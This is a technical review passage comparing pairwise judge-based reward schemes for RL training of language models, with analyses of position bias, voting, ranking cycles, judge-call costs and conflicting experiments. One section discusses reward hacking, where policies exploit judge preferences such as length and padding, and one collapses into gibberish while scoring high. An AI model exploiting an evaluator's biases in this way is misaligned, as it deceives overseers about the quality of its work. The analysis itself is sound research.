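All-pairs ranking cannot use a fixed order, because one rollout in each pair has to come first. The program can randomise the order, as in the RRC experiments, or have the judge read each pair in both orders, as in *ArenaRL*. Randomising prevents a systematic advantage but turns the bias into noise. In close contests, a judge that picks the first response 60% of the time needs about 9% more comparisons than an unbiased judge to separate two rollouts as reliably, and one that picks it 90% of the time needs 7.7 times as many. With a fixed order, or with both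 orders, the 60% judge needs only 4% more judge calls than an unbiased one, and the 90% judge needs 2.8 times as many.

A balanced schedule would achieve much the same without extra calls. In a group of eight, the program can put each rollout first in three or four of its seven comparisons. Position bias then adds less than one win to the difference between any two rollouts' expected win counts.

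### Random errors and repeated votes

The same judge can also give different answers to the same question. In the *ArenaRL* experiments, when the judge scored responses one at a time, its repeated scores for one response varied about as much as its scores for different responses in the group. Pairwise verdicts vary too, especially when the judge samples new reasoning each time.

Majority voting reduces this kind of error. In the RRC experiments with anchors, Wang and colleagues compared single verdicts with the majority of eight. For policies that reasoned before answering, voting raised the AlpacaEval2 win rate from 35.8% to 37.5% with the smaller judge and from 39.4% to 41.3% with the larger. For policies that answered directly, the win rate rose from 32.8% to 34.9% with the smaller judge but fell from 35.2% to 34.8% with the larger. Each figure has a sampling error of about 1.7 points,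 so the three gains are suggestive, but none is conclusive on its own.

Voting helps only if the judge's errors differ from one vote to the next. Jia and colleagues found that eight votes raised their judge's accuracy from 57.5% to 59.2% on one set of writing comparisons and from 54.8% to 57.6% on another. If the votes had been independent, each with the single-vote accuracy, the majority would have been right about 66% and 60% of the time. Most of the judge's disagreements with the recorded preferences therefore seem to recur from vote to vote, and more votes would not remove them.

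Repeated votes can strengthen position bias. In the RRC procedure, the judge votes several times "under identical inputs", which suggests that the order of the responses stays the same. Suppose the judge picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. With eight votes, the first response wins a majority 59% of the time, loses 17% of the time and ties otherwise, so it wins 77% of the contests that aren't tied. Taking four votes in each order would remove this advantage without requiring more votes.

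For a fixed number of judge calls, more anchors can be better than more votes. Let $p_a$ be the probability that a rollout beats anchor $a$. If the program uses $n$ random anchors, takes $V$ votes on each and counts every vote separately, the rollout's share of wins has variance

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_a)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb E[p_a(1-p_a)]}{nV}$$

The second term depends only on the total number of votes, $nV$, while the first shrinks as the number of anchors grows. A rollout's 64 votes therefore give a more precise estimate when spread over 64 anchors than when spread over eight. The benefit is smaller for the difference between two rollouts, because they share anchors and part of the first term cancels. Opponents are harder to add in all-pairs ranking, since each one is another rollout that must be sampled.

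### Early defeats and unlucky references

A wrong verdict does less damage when there are more verdicts to offset it. The table shows the chance that the best of eight rollouts gets a negative advantage, so that training makes that rollout less likely. This assumes the judge has a 20% chance of error in each comparison, independent of its other errors and of the gap in quality.

| Scheme | Chance of penalising the best rollout |
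| --- | --- |
| One in-group reference, one vote | 20% |
| One knockout | 20% |
| Three knockouts | 6% |
| All pairs | 3% |

With one in-group reference, as in BRPO, a single verdict decides the sign of the advantage. (The table assumes that the best rollout is not the reference.) In a knockout, a rollout that wrongly loses in the first round also can't earn points in later rounds. In all-pairs ranking, the same error takes away one of the rollout's seven possible wins.

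*ArenaRL* reduces early defeats by seeding the tournament. The group includes the policy's greedy response, and the judge compares every other rollout with it to produce a provisional ranking. The program then pairs the highest seed with the lowest, so strong rollouts are less likely to meet early. If two rollouts lose in the same round, their average scores from earlier matches decide which ranks higher. A wrong verdict can still eliminate a good rollout.

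Repeating the knockout helps with both problems in theory, but Yang and colleagues found no consistent benefit in training. After the first epoch, policies trained with one, two, three, four and eight knockouts scored 42.4, 51.0, 52.3, 46.3 and 47.0 on research tasks. After the second, they scored 50.2, 53.0, 47.8, 55.0 and 53.8. The policy trained with three knockouts had the highest score after the first epoch and the lowest after the second. More accurate rewards should not produce such a pattern, so chance differences between training runs probably account for much of it.

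An unusual reference creates errors that the whole group shares. If the judge overrates a reference because of a catchy opening, nearly all the other rollouts lose to it. BRPO drops the prompt when the verdicts are too one-sided, but if it keeps the prompt, good rollouts get an advantage of −1 for losing to the overrated reference. An overrated anchor causes the same error in every group on that prompt throughout training, but with eight anchors it affects only one-eighth of the verdicts, and GRPO cancels the losses that all the rollouts share.

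*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that no one had explicitly measured how much performance BRPO loses by using a single reference. The closest evidence is the pivot experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, in which comparing every pair produced better chat policies.

### Resolving cycles

Comparing every pair can produce verdicts that are inconsistent with any ranking. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair of three vaccine explanations, A, B and C. A beats B by 7–1, B beats C by 6–2, and C beats A by 5–3. Each explanation has one win, so rewards based on win counts would be equal and all three advantages would be zero.

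The Kemeny rule chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Here that order is A, B, C, which contradicts eight votes: one for B over A, two for C over B and five for C over A. The next best order, C, A, B, contradicts ten, and the worst, C, B, A, contradicts 16. The rule therefore overrides the majority for C over A, the closest of the three results.

This order gives the explanations advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, as if the judge had been unanimous. Counting individual votes would preserve more of the uncertainty. A has ten votes, while B and C have seven each, so their advantages would be +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The Kemeny order separates B from C even though they won the same number of votes.

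Wang and colleagues prove that the Kemeny rule finds the ranking with the greatest agreement, but their program uses a faster approximation. It goes through the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, fixing each pair's order and any order that follows from those already fixed, and ignores results that would complete a cycle. In the vaccine example, it fixes A over B and B over C, which puts A over C, so it discards C's 5–3 win over A.

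With four or more responses, the approximation can give a very different ranking from the exact rule. Suppose A beats B by 7–1, B beats both C and D by 8–0, C and D each beat A by 6–2, and C beats D by 5–3. The exact rule ranks A last, giving it the lowest reward, because that order overrides only A's win over B. The approximation fixes B's two wins and then A's win over B, which overrides both of A's losses and puts A first, with the highest reward. For groups of eight, a program could avoid this by checking all 40,320 possible orders, which would take little time compared with running the judge.

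Cycles are probably common enough to matter. A group of eight rollouts contains 56 sets of three, so if 4–8% of those sets formed cycles, the rate that Xu, Ruis and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo, the group would contain two to four cycles on average. The benefit of resolving them is less certain. In the RRC ablation, removing the adjustment lowered the AlpacaEval2 result by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 points with the larger, but both differences are within the range of chance. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, by 1.3 and 1.5 points.

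The ablation also raises doubt about whether voting helps in self-comparison. The RRC results with eight votes include the cycle adjustment, and with the larger judge the two changes together raised the AlpacaEval2 result from 38.7% to 40.0%. If the ablation started from the version with both changes, voting alone would have given 38.1%, slightly below the 38.7% from single verdicts.

With anchors, the program never has to resolve a cycle between rollouts, but the judge can still be inconsistent. If one rollout beats only the first of two anchors and another beats only the second, they tie, even if the judge would have preferred one of them in a direct comparison. A knockout tournament also never has to resolve a cycle, because it skips the comparisons that would reveal one.

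### Preferences that a policy can exploit

The most damaging errors are consistent preferences for something other than quality, because a policy can learn to satisfy them. Suppose the judge treats each extra hundred words as worth $c$ points of quality. A rollout of quality $q_i$ and length $\ell_i$, in hundreds of words, then competes as if its quality were

$$q_i+c\,\ell_i$$

When opponents are close in quality, the advantages GRPO computes from expected wins depend on this sum minus its group average. The result is nearly the same with anchors and with self-comparison, so neither scheme removes the incentive to write more. Extra votes do not remove it either, because they only make the estimate of the judge's biased preference more precise.

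Over a longer training run, the two schemes can affect response length differently. In self-comparison, longer rollouts continue to beat shorter ones however long the average response becomes. With anchors, once every rollout beats every anchor, the reward stops favoring longer responses, but it also stops favoring better ones. Anchors also give the developer a fixed standard for length, which Zhao and colleagues used to limit long responses. If the limit were instead set relative to other rollouts, the whole group could grow longer together.

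The main evidence that pairwise rewards resist exploitation comes from Jia and colleagues, who found that Writing-Zero padded its responses less than the policy trained with a discriminative reward model did. Writing-Zero's unnecessary explanations of its own work were even shorter than those of a model fine-tuned on examples.

| Model | Response length | Explanation length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminative reward model with GRPO | 1,872 | 417 |
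| Pairwise judge with BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on examples, no reinforcement learning | 1,251 | 125 |

The policy trained with the discriminative model also began to produce gibberish, but it scored 8.87 on the public WritingBench test, against 8.29 for Writing-Zero. A separate reward model that agreed well with human ratings gave it 2.83 and Writing-Zero 3.84. A benchmark that uses a model as its judge can therefore have the same weakness as the reward.

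These results do not isolate the effect of ranking, because the reward model changed along with the algorithm. The discriminative model was the more accurate one on the researchers' creative-writing comparisons, at 64.7% against 57.5%, so accuracy on existing responses did not predict resistance to exploitation. A cleaner test would convert the discriminative model's scores into wins and losses and train another policy on them with BRPO.

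The difference was smaller when training started from a model that had already learned from examples. Human raters compared the resulting policies on 166 prompts. They preferred the policy trained with the pairwise judge on 28, preferred the policy trained with the discriminative model on 18, and rated the two equal on 120. This gap could easily be due to chance.

Fixed anchors do not always prevent exploitation. Reflection AI used them in Beam's first run, and the policy still collapsed as it learned to exploit the judge. There was no matching run with self-comparison, so the result does not show how the choice of ranking scheme affected the collapse.

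### Counting judge calls

The number of judge calls depends on the group size $m$ and how the program chooses opponents. The table assumes that the judge votes once per comparison and, except in the seeded knockout, sees each pair in only one order.

| Scheme | Formula | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in-group reference | $m-1$ or $m$ | 7 or 8 | 31 or 32 |
| Three binary knockouts | $3(m-1)$ | 21 | 93 |
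| All pairs | $m(m-1)/2$ | 28 | 496 |
| ArenaRL's seeded knockout, both orders | $4(m-1)$ | 28 | 124 |
| Eight anchors | $8m$ | 64 | 256 |

A single in-group reference needs eight calls only if the program also compares the reference with itself. For the seeded knockout, *RankBuffer* counts seven matches for the provisional ranking and seven for the tournament, with each match judged in both orders. Eight votes per comparison would raise the total for eight rollouts to 224 calls with all pairs and 512 with anchors.

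Anchors therefore save calls only in large groups or when there are few of them. With $n$ anchors, the program makes $mn$ comparisons, which is fewer than all pairs only if

$$n<\frac{m-1}{2}$$

With eight rollouts, anchor-guided ranking needs fewer comparisons than self-comparison only if it uses at most three anchors. The main RRC experiments used eight anchors, so anchor-guided ranking needed 36 more comparisons per prompt. Even with 16 rollouts, eight anchors would require 128 comparisons, compared with 120 for all pairs.

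Wang and colleagues say that anchors reduce the number of comparisons from $\mathcal O(m\log m)$ for self-comparison to $\mathcal O(mn)$. But their formula for self-comparison is $m(m-1)/2$, which grows with the square of the group size, and their published algorithm judges every pair. They correctly state the condition under which anchors need fewer comparisons and call it typical in practice, although their main setting does not meet it.

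A sorting algorithm can rank $m$ rollouts with on the order of $m\log m$ comparisons. Merge sort can order eight rollouts in at most 17. It infers the remaining results instead of calling the judge, so it works well only if the judge is consistent. If self-comparison needed only $m\log m$ comparisons, anchors would be at an even greater disadvantage, because using eight anchors would take far more than 17 comparisons.

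Measured call counts agree with the formulas. *RankBuffer* tested one version of anchor-guided ranking with seven anchors from a public dataset, which should need twice as many judge calls as comparing all pairs. Over the full training run, the judge answered 218,914 requests with anchors and 104,028 with all pairs. The paper's table lists the same number of judge tokens for both methods, 200,817,235, which is probably a copying error.

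### Calls and training time

The RRC training times point in the opposite direction from the call counts. They come from runs with 8-billion-parameter models.

| Reward | Comparisons per prompt | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's probability | 8 | 10.5 hours |
| Self-comparison | 28 | 13.2 hours |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 10.6 hours |
| Self-comparison, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 hours |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 hours |

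Wang and colleagues attribute the efficiency of anchors to generating them in advance, which took an hour. Training then took about nine hours. Generating anchors in advance explains why producing them does not slow down each update, but it cannot explain why self-comparison takes longer, because self-comparison needs no anchors.

The number of judge calls cannot explain the difference either. With anchors, going from eight comparisons per prompt to 64 added 0.1 hours, while with self-comparison, going from eight to 28 added 2.7 hours. According to the paper, the extra ranking computation in self-comparison takes about 0.5 milliseconds per batch, which is far too little to account for the delay. Some other part of the system must have caused most of it.

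With self-comparison, the program may have waited for all eight rollouts before comparing any of them, whereas with anchors it could compare each rollout as soon as the policy finished it. The serving software may also have reused its processing of the anchors' text. Or the policy trained by self-comparison may have written longer responses, which take longer to generate and judge. The paper gives neither response lengths nor a breakdown of the time, so the cause is unknown.

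Other experiments confirm that the number of calls predicts training time poorly. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, comparing all pairs and running four knockouts each required 28 calls per prompt, but training took 88.6 hours with all pairs and 73.1 hours with knockouts. Three knockouts required 21 calls and took 67.8 hours, while one knockout required seven calls and took 59.7 hours. Training with rewards from separate scores took 11.5 hours on average, with about eight calls per prompt in the simplest version. A knockout's rounds must run one after another, which might explain why even a single knockout was slow, but not why four were faster than comparing all pairs.

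Scoring each response separately may also preserve a judge's reasoning without the extra calls that comparisons require. Song and colleagues used pairwise preferences to train a judge that writes a critique of one response and then scores it. This judge needs eight calls for a group of eight responses, whereas RRM, an existing pairwise judge, needed 32 because it compared each response with four others. Judging took 210 seconds per training step with the new judge and 560 with RM-R1, another pairwise judge. The new judge took 22 hours longer to train but shortened reinforcement learning by 61 hours.

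The judge that scored each response separately used less compute and also trained good policies. A 7-billion-parameter model started at 47.9% on a set of difficult exam questions and reached 54.0% with one score per response, higher than the policy trained with RRM. With four scores per response, which took about as much compute as the pairwise judges, it reached 56.6% and overtook the policy trained with RM-R1. But exam questions have correct answers, so the result may not apply to creative writing or conversation, where separate scores are harder to calibrate.

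## Experiments that compare the two schemes

Two research groups have compared policies trained with self-comparison to policies trained with fixed anchors, and their results conflict. Wang and colleagues got slightly better policies from anchors. In *RankBuffer*, self-comparison gave the best policy, and anchors gave a worse policy than ordinary scores did.

### A small lead for anchors

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 examples and then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 open-ended prompts. They used eight rollouts per prompt and, for anchor-guided ranking (AGR), eight anchors per prompt. The judges were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of 40,500 human preferences with written reasons. In half of the runs the policy reasoned before answering, but the judge saw only the answer. The researchers repeated the comparison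 with a Qwen2.5-7B policy and the smaller judge.

The table gives AlpacaEval2 win rates, in percent. GPT-5 was the final evaluator, and the scoring corrects for response length.

| Policy and judge | Before RL | Judge's probability | Self-comparison | Anchors | Self-comparison, 8 votes | Anchors, 8 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, reasoning, 8B judge | 27.4 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
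| Llama, reasoning, 3B judge | 27.4 | 31.4 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 37.8 | 37.5 |
| Llama, direct answers, 8B judge | 23.7 | 32.3 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Llama, direct answers, 3B judge | 23.7 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning, 3B judge | 27.1 | 30.9 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen, direct answers, 3B judge | 25.6 | 28.1 | 34.8 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 33.8 |

Both ranking schemes beat the judge's probability in every row. With single verdicts, self-comparison beat it by an average of 4.0 points and anchors by 3.9.

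The two schemes perform about the same on AlpacaEval2. Across the 12 pairs of runs, anchors led in six, self-comparison led in five and one pair tied, and the average gap was almost zero. The anchors' advantage comes from the other four benchmarks. ArenaHardV2 compares a model's responses to 500 difficult requests with GPT-4's, WildBench scores responses to 1,024 user requests one at a time, and MMLU-Redux and MATH-500 test knowledge and mathematics.

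| Benchmark | Average lead of anchors (points) | Pairs of runs in which anchors led |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval2 | 0.0 | 6 of 12 |
| ArenaHardV2 | 0.8 | 12 of 12 |
| WildBench | 1.2 | 10 of 12 |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.3 | 9 of 12 |
| MATH-500 | 1.9 | 12 of 12 |

Most of these leads are too small to mean much individually, since a MATH-500 score, for example, has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. Their consistency is more persuasive. If the schemes were equally good and the runs independent, one or the other would win all 12 pairs on a given benchmark about once in 2,000 attempts. The runs were not fully independent, because they shared test questions and probably anchors, but anchors probably had a small real advantage in this setting.

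That advantage was largest for Qwen on knowledge and mathematics. When the Qwen policy reasoned, self-comparison with single verdicts lowered its MMLU-Redux accuracy from 60.3% to 58.4%, while anchors raised it to 62.6%. Competition between near-identical rollouts might explain this, though the experiments did not test it. If all eight answers to a factual question are correct, self-comparison still ranks them and makes half of them less likely, whereas anchors more often let them tie.

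### Matched judge calls

Ranking-based rewards use more judge calls than the probability reward, which compares each rollout only with the policy's greedy response, so Wang and colleagues also tested the probability reward with majority voting over repeated calls. With the 3-billion-parameter judge and a reasoning Llama policy, voting raised its AlpacaEval2 result from 31.4% to 32.8%, still below anchors at 35.8% and self-comparison at 36.4%. Comparing a rollout with several opponents was therefore more useful than repeating the comparison with the greedy response. The difference nearly disappeared on MATH-500, where the probability reward with voting scored 45.2%, self-comparison 45.6% and anchors 46.4%.

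According to the paper, all the methods used the same number of calls, but this cannot be exactly true of both ranking schemes. With eight rollouts, self-comparison needs 28 calls and comparison with eight anchors needs 64. No run compared the two schemes using roughly the same number of calls, which would mean giving AGR three or four anchors, for 24 or 32 calls.

### No direct measure of stability

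Wang and colleagues attribute the anchors' advantage to stability, but their results do not measure it. They report one figure for each setting, without error bars or repeated runs from different random seeds. Differences between such runs would show how reliably each scheme trains a good policy.

Keeping only the best saved version of each policy also hides instability, since a run that peaked and then collapsed could score as well as one that improved steadily. The selection can even favour an erratic run, because it keeps the highest of several varying results.

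### A large lead for self-comparison

*RankBuffer* trained a Qwen3-8B policy on prompts from Nectar, with eight rollouts per prompt. The judge was an off-the-shelf Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. For each prompt, it applied three to five weighted criteria, which another model had written after reading Nectar's seven ranked responses. Both RRC schemes were baselines for a third method, so the researchers had no obvious reason to favour either.

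| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench v2 | WritingBench | Average | Judge calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 31.11 | 9.30 | 37.23 | 62.49 | 35.03 | – |
| Fixed anchors (AGR) | 71.74 | 23.30 | 46.61 | 64.79 | 51.61 | 218,914 |
| Separate scores with GRPO | 72.73 | 27.50 | 46.57 | 65.42 | 53.06 | 31,374 |
| Three knockouts | 80.75 | 29.50 | 48.87 | 68.16 | 56.82 | 84,000 |
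| RankBuffer | 82.80 | 30.20 | 48.79 | 67.27 | 57.27 | 36,861 |
| Seeded knockout (ArenaRL) | 82.24 | 30.30 | 49.87 | 67.48 | 57.47 | 101,388 |
| Self-comparison (SCR) | 82.92 | 29.80 | 49.41 | 68.70 | 57.71 | 104,028 |

Self-comparison scored 6.1 points higher than anchors on average and 11.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, where the sampling error of the difference is about two points. Using anchors took seven times as many judge calls as scoring each sample separately, yet produced a slightly worse policy.

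These results also lack error bars, but the same table includes a near-duplicate of SCR that gives some idea of the noise. This second all-pairs method, which ranks rollouts by win rate and allows ties, averaged 56.38, 1.3 points less than SCR. Differences of about a point may therefore be due to chance, and the top four methods are too close to rank. The anchors' shortfall is several times larger, and AGR had the lowest average of all the ranking-based methods and variants in the paper.

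RankBuffer, which sorts rollouts using stored responses, nearly matched self-comparison with 35% as many judge calls. It reduced the number of tokens by less, because most of its calls include all the stored responses. The paper lists the same token total for SCR and AGR. That total works out to 1,930 tokens per call for SCR, close to the 1,827 of the other all-pairs method, but only 917 for AGR. The total therefore probably belongs to SCR, and the number of calls is a safer measure of how much judging AGR requires.

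### Why the results disagree

The source of the anchors is the most obvious difference. Wang and colleagues sampled them from a reference policy, so the anchors were probably close in quality to the rollouts when training began. The AGR runs in *RankBuffer* used Nectar's seven responses, which came from other models and predate Qwen3. *RankBuffer* explains this choice by saying that the RRC paper does not name a public reference model. The AGR runs could still have used anchors sampled from Qwen3-8B before training, since one version of RankBuffer already stores the policy's first rollouts.

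Responses from other models can also differ from the rollouts in style. If the judge prefers Qwen3's formatting to that of the older responses, every rollout wins more comparisons because of a feature they all share, and those extra wins don't help identify the best rollout.

Older anchors would also saturate sooner. RankBuffer's stored responses show that the policy was surpassing many of Nectar's best responses by the end of the first epoch. Suppose its rollouts always beat a prompt's six weaker anchors and beat the strongest 90% of the time. The seven anchors then provide no more information than the strongest alone, and if the verdicts are independent, 43% of groups have no signal. Self-comparison would still rank the rollouts in those groups.

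The AGR policy learned a great deal, so its anchors must have been informative for part of the training. By the evaluator's standards, the final policy would beat the starting one about 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the RRC policy trained with anchors and the larger judge. Anchors therefore had more time to become outdated in the RankBuffer experiments.

One ablation supports this explanation. A version of RankBuffer that updated its anchors but let rollouts in the same interval tie averaged 54.34, about halfway between AGR and the full method. Outdated anchors and unresolved ties may therefore each account for part of the shortfall. The evidence is indirect, because that version also showed the judge all the anchors at once. The paper doesn't report the rollouts' win rate against the Nectar responses or the share of groups with equal rewards, which would show directly whether AGR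 saturated.

The choice of checkpoint could widen the gap. *RankBuffer* reports every policy after 200 steps, whereas the RRC experiments kept the best checkpoint. If a policy trained with anchors peaks early and then declines, as one did against a weak opponent in the Elo-Evolve experiments, the decline would lower its reported result in *RankBuffer* but not in the RRC experiments.

A stronger policy does not by itself make anchors fail. In the RRC experiments, comparing samples with anchors still worked better on most benchmarks than comparing them with one another when Qwen2.5 replaced Llama as the policy. The policy's strength matters mainly relative to the strength of the anchors, and a strong policy can be used to generate strong anchors.

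The judge may also affect how the schemes compare. The RankBuffer judge decoded deterministically, so it always gave the same verdict on the same input. A consistent judge makes the schemes differ more, because rollouts that fall between the same two anchors tie, while self-comparison separates them. Self-comparison benefits if the judge is also accurate about small differences. The RRC results do not show this pattern, though. In the Llama runs, anchors led by an average of 0.7 points across all five benchmarks with the smaller judge and 1.0 with the larger.

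A more serious concern is that the RankBuffer experiments, unlike the RRC experiments, used one model as both training judge and evaluator. Self-comparison rewards that model's preferences throughout training, including any unrelated to quality, while anchors stop rewarding them once saturated. Part of the 6.1-point gap could therefore reflect how thoroughly each policy learned those preferences. Testing the saved RankBuffer policies with a different evaluator would measure this effect without further training.

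The most likely main cause is that the anchors were unsuitable and saturated early, and the shared evaluator probably exaggerated the result. If so, the two sets of experiments are compatible, because anchors can match self-comparison while they are close to the policy's level but do worse once the policy is far better than they are. Repeating the RankBuffer comparison with anchors from the untrained Qwen3-8B, several random seeds and recorded win rates would test this explanation. If AGR then scored close to 57 points, the Nectar responses were the problem. If it stayed near 52 with high win rates, even well-matched anchors would have become obsolete within 200 steps.

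### One common opponent or every pair

Saturation cannot explain a third result, because responses were always compared with newly sampled ones. Aggarwal and colleagues compared their pivot scheme, which pairs every rollout with one random member of the group, with a scheme that compares every pair. The same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model served as policy and judge, and training used 1,000 prompts from real conversations. GPT-4o evaluated the AlpacaEval responses, and GPT-4.1 evaluated the Arena-Hard responses.

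| Reward | Judge calls for eight rollouts | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | – | 37.5 | 39.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Separate scores | 8 | 40.1 | 46.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pivot | 14 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every pair | 56 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every set of three | at least 56 | 42.0 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

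Comparing every pair gave the better policy in every column. The evidence is clearest on the hard prompts, where the reported intervals are 7.7 to 9.3 for comparing every pair and 5.5 to 7.1 for comparing with the pivot. On creative writing the intervals overlap. The reported intervals cover uncertainty in the evaluation but not variation between training runs.

The pivot policy was also hard to distinguish from the one trained on separate scores. It was slightly better on three measures and 3.4 points worse on the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate. Using a single common opponent therefore seems to lose much of the benefit of comparison, even when that opponent comes from the current policy.

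This experiment does not show whether the pivot did worse because it was only one opponent or because it used a quarter of the judge calls. Judging each pivot pair four times as often would separate the two causes. Having the judge read three rollouts together helped only on hard prompts, so extra judging does not always help.

All-pairs comparison was also competitive with discriminative reward models with 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2, the best public model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, trained a policy that scored 43.0 on length-corrected AlpacaEval, 6.0 on hard prompts and 8.4 on creative writing. The policy trained with Athene-RM, another such model, scored higher on creative writing, at 15.8, but only 38.0 on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on hard prompts. The much smaller pairwise judge gave the most even results across the three measures, though the comparison changes both the reward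 model and the way it produces rewards.

### Writing-Zero and a discriminative reward model

Jia and colleagues made a similar comparison for creative writing. They trained one policy with a pairwise judge and BRPO, which compares each rollout with a random member of its group, and another with a discriminative reward model and GRPO. They applied both methods to the Qwen3-32B base model, which had no instruction training, and to a company model already fine-tuned on examples.

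| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | Company test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base | Discriminative model, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base | Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Base | Pairwise judge, BRPO, two votes | 8.35 | 3.86 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned | Discriminative model, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

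The two tests give opposite results on which reward worked better. Training with the discriminative model scores higher on WritingBench from both starting points, while training with the pairwise judge scores higher on the company's test. The company's test has 211 user requests, scored by a separate reward model trained on human preferences between earlier responses to the same requests. It is probably the more reliable test for the base model, because the policy trained with the discriminative model had begun to write gibberish. For the fine-tuned model, the gap is much smaller on both tests.

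The human ratings are stronger evidence that BRPO improves a policy than that it beats the alternative. On 166 requests, raters preferred Writing-R1, the policy trained with BRPO, to its fine-tuned starting model 47 times, preferred the starting model 13 times and rated the two equal 106 times. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance. Raters also preferred Writing-R1 to the policy trained with the discriminative model, by 28 to 18, but that lead could easily be due to chance.

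The pairwise judge achieved this with less training than the discriminative model, which learned from about 200,000 preference pairs. The judge learned from about 10,000 pairs on writing, and Jia and colleagues stopped its training early. Their procedure discarded any pair that the judge got right on every attempt or on none, which eventually meant more than 95% of pairs. A fully trained judge might have widened Writing-Zero's lead.

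The reward model changed along with the algorithm, so the gain may not come from self-comparison. Running GRPO with the same pairwise judge and all-pairs win counts would show how much BRPO itself contributed. Jia and colleagues claim, without testing it, that an outdated reference holds back learning. Adding a run with anchors from the base model would test this.
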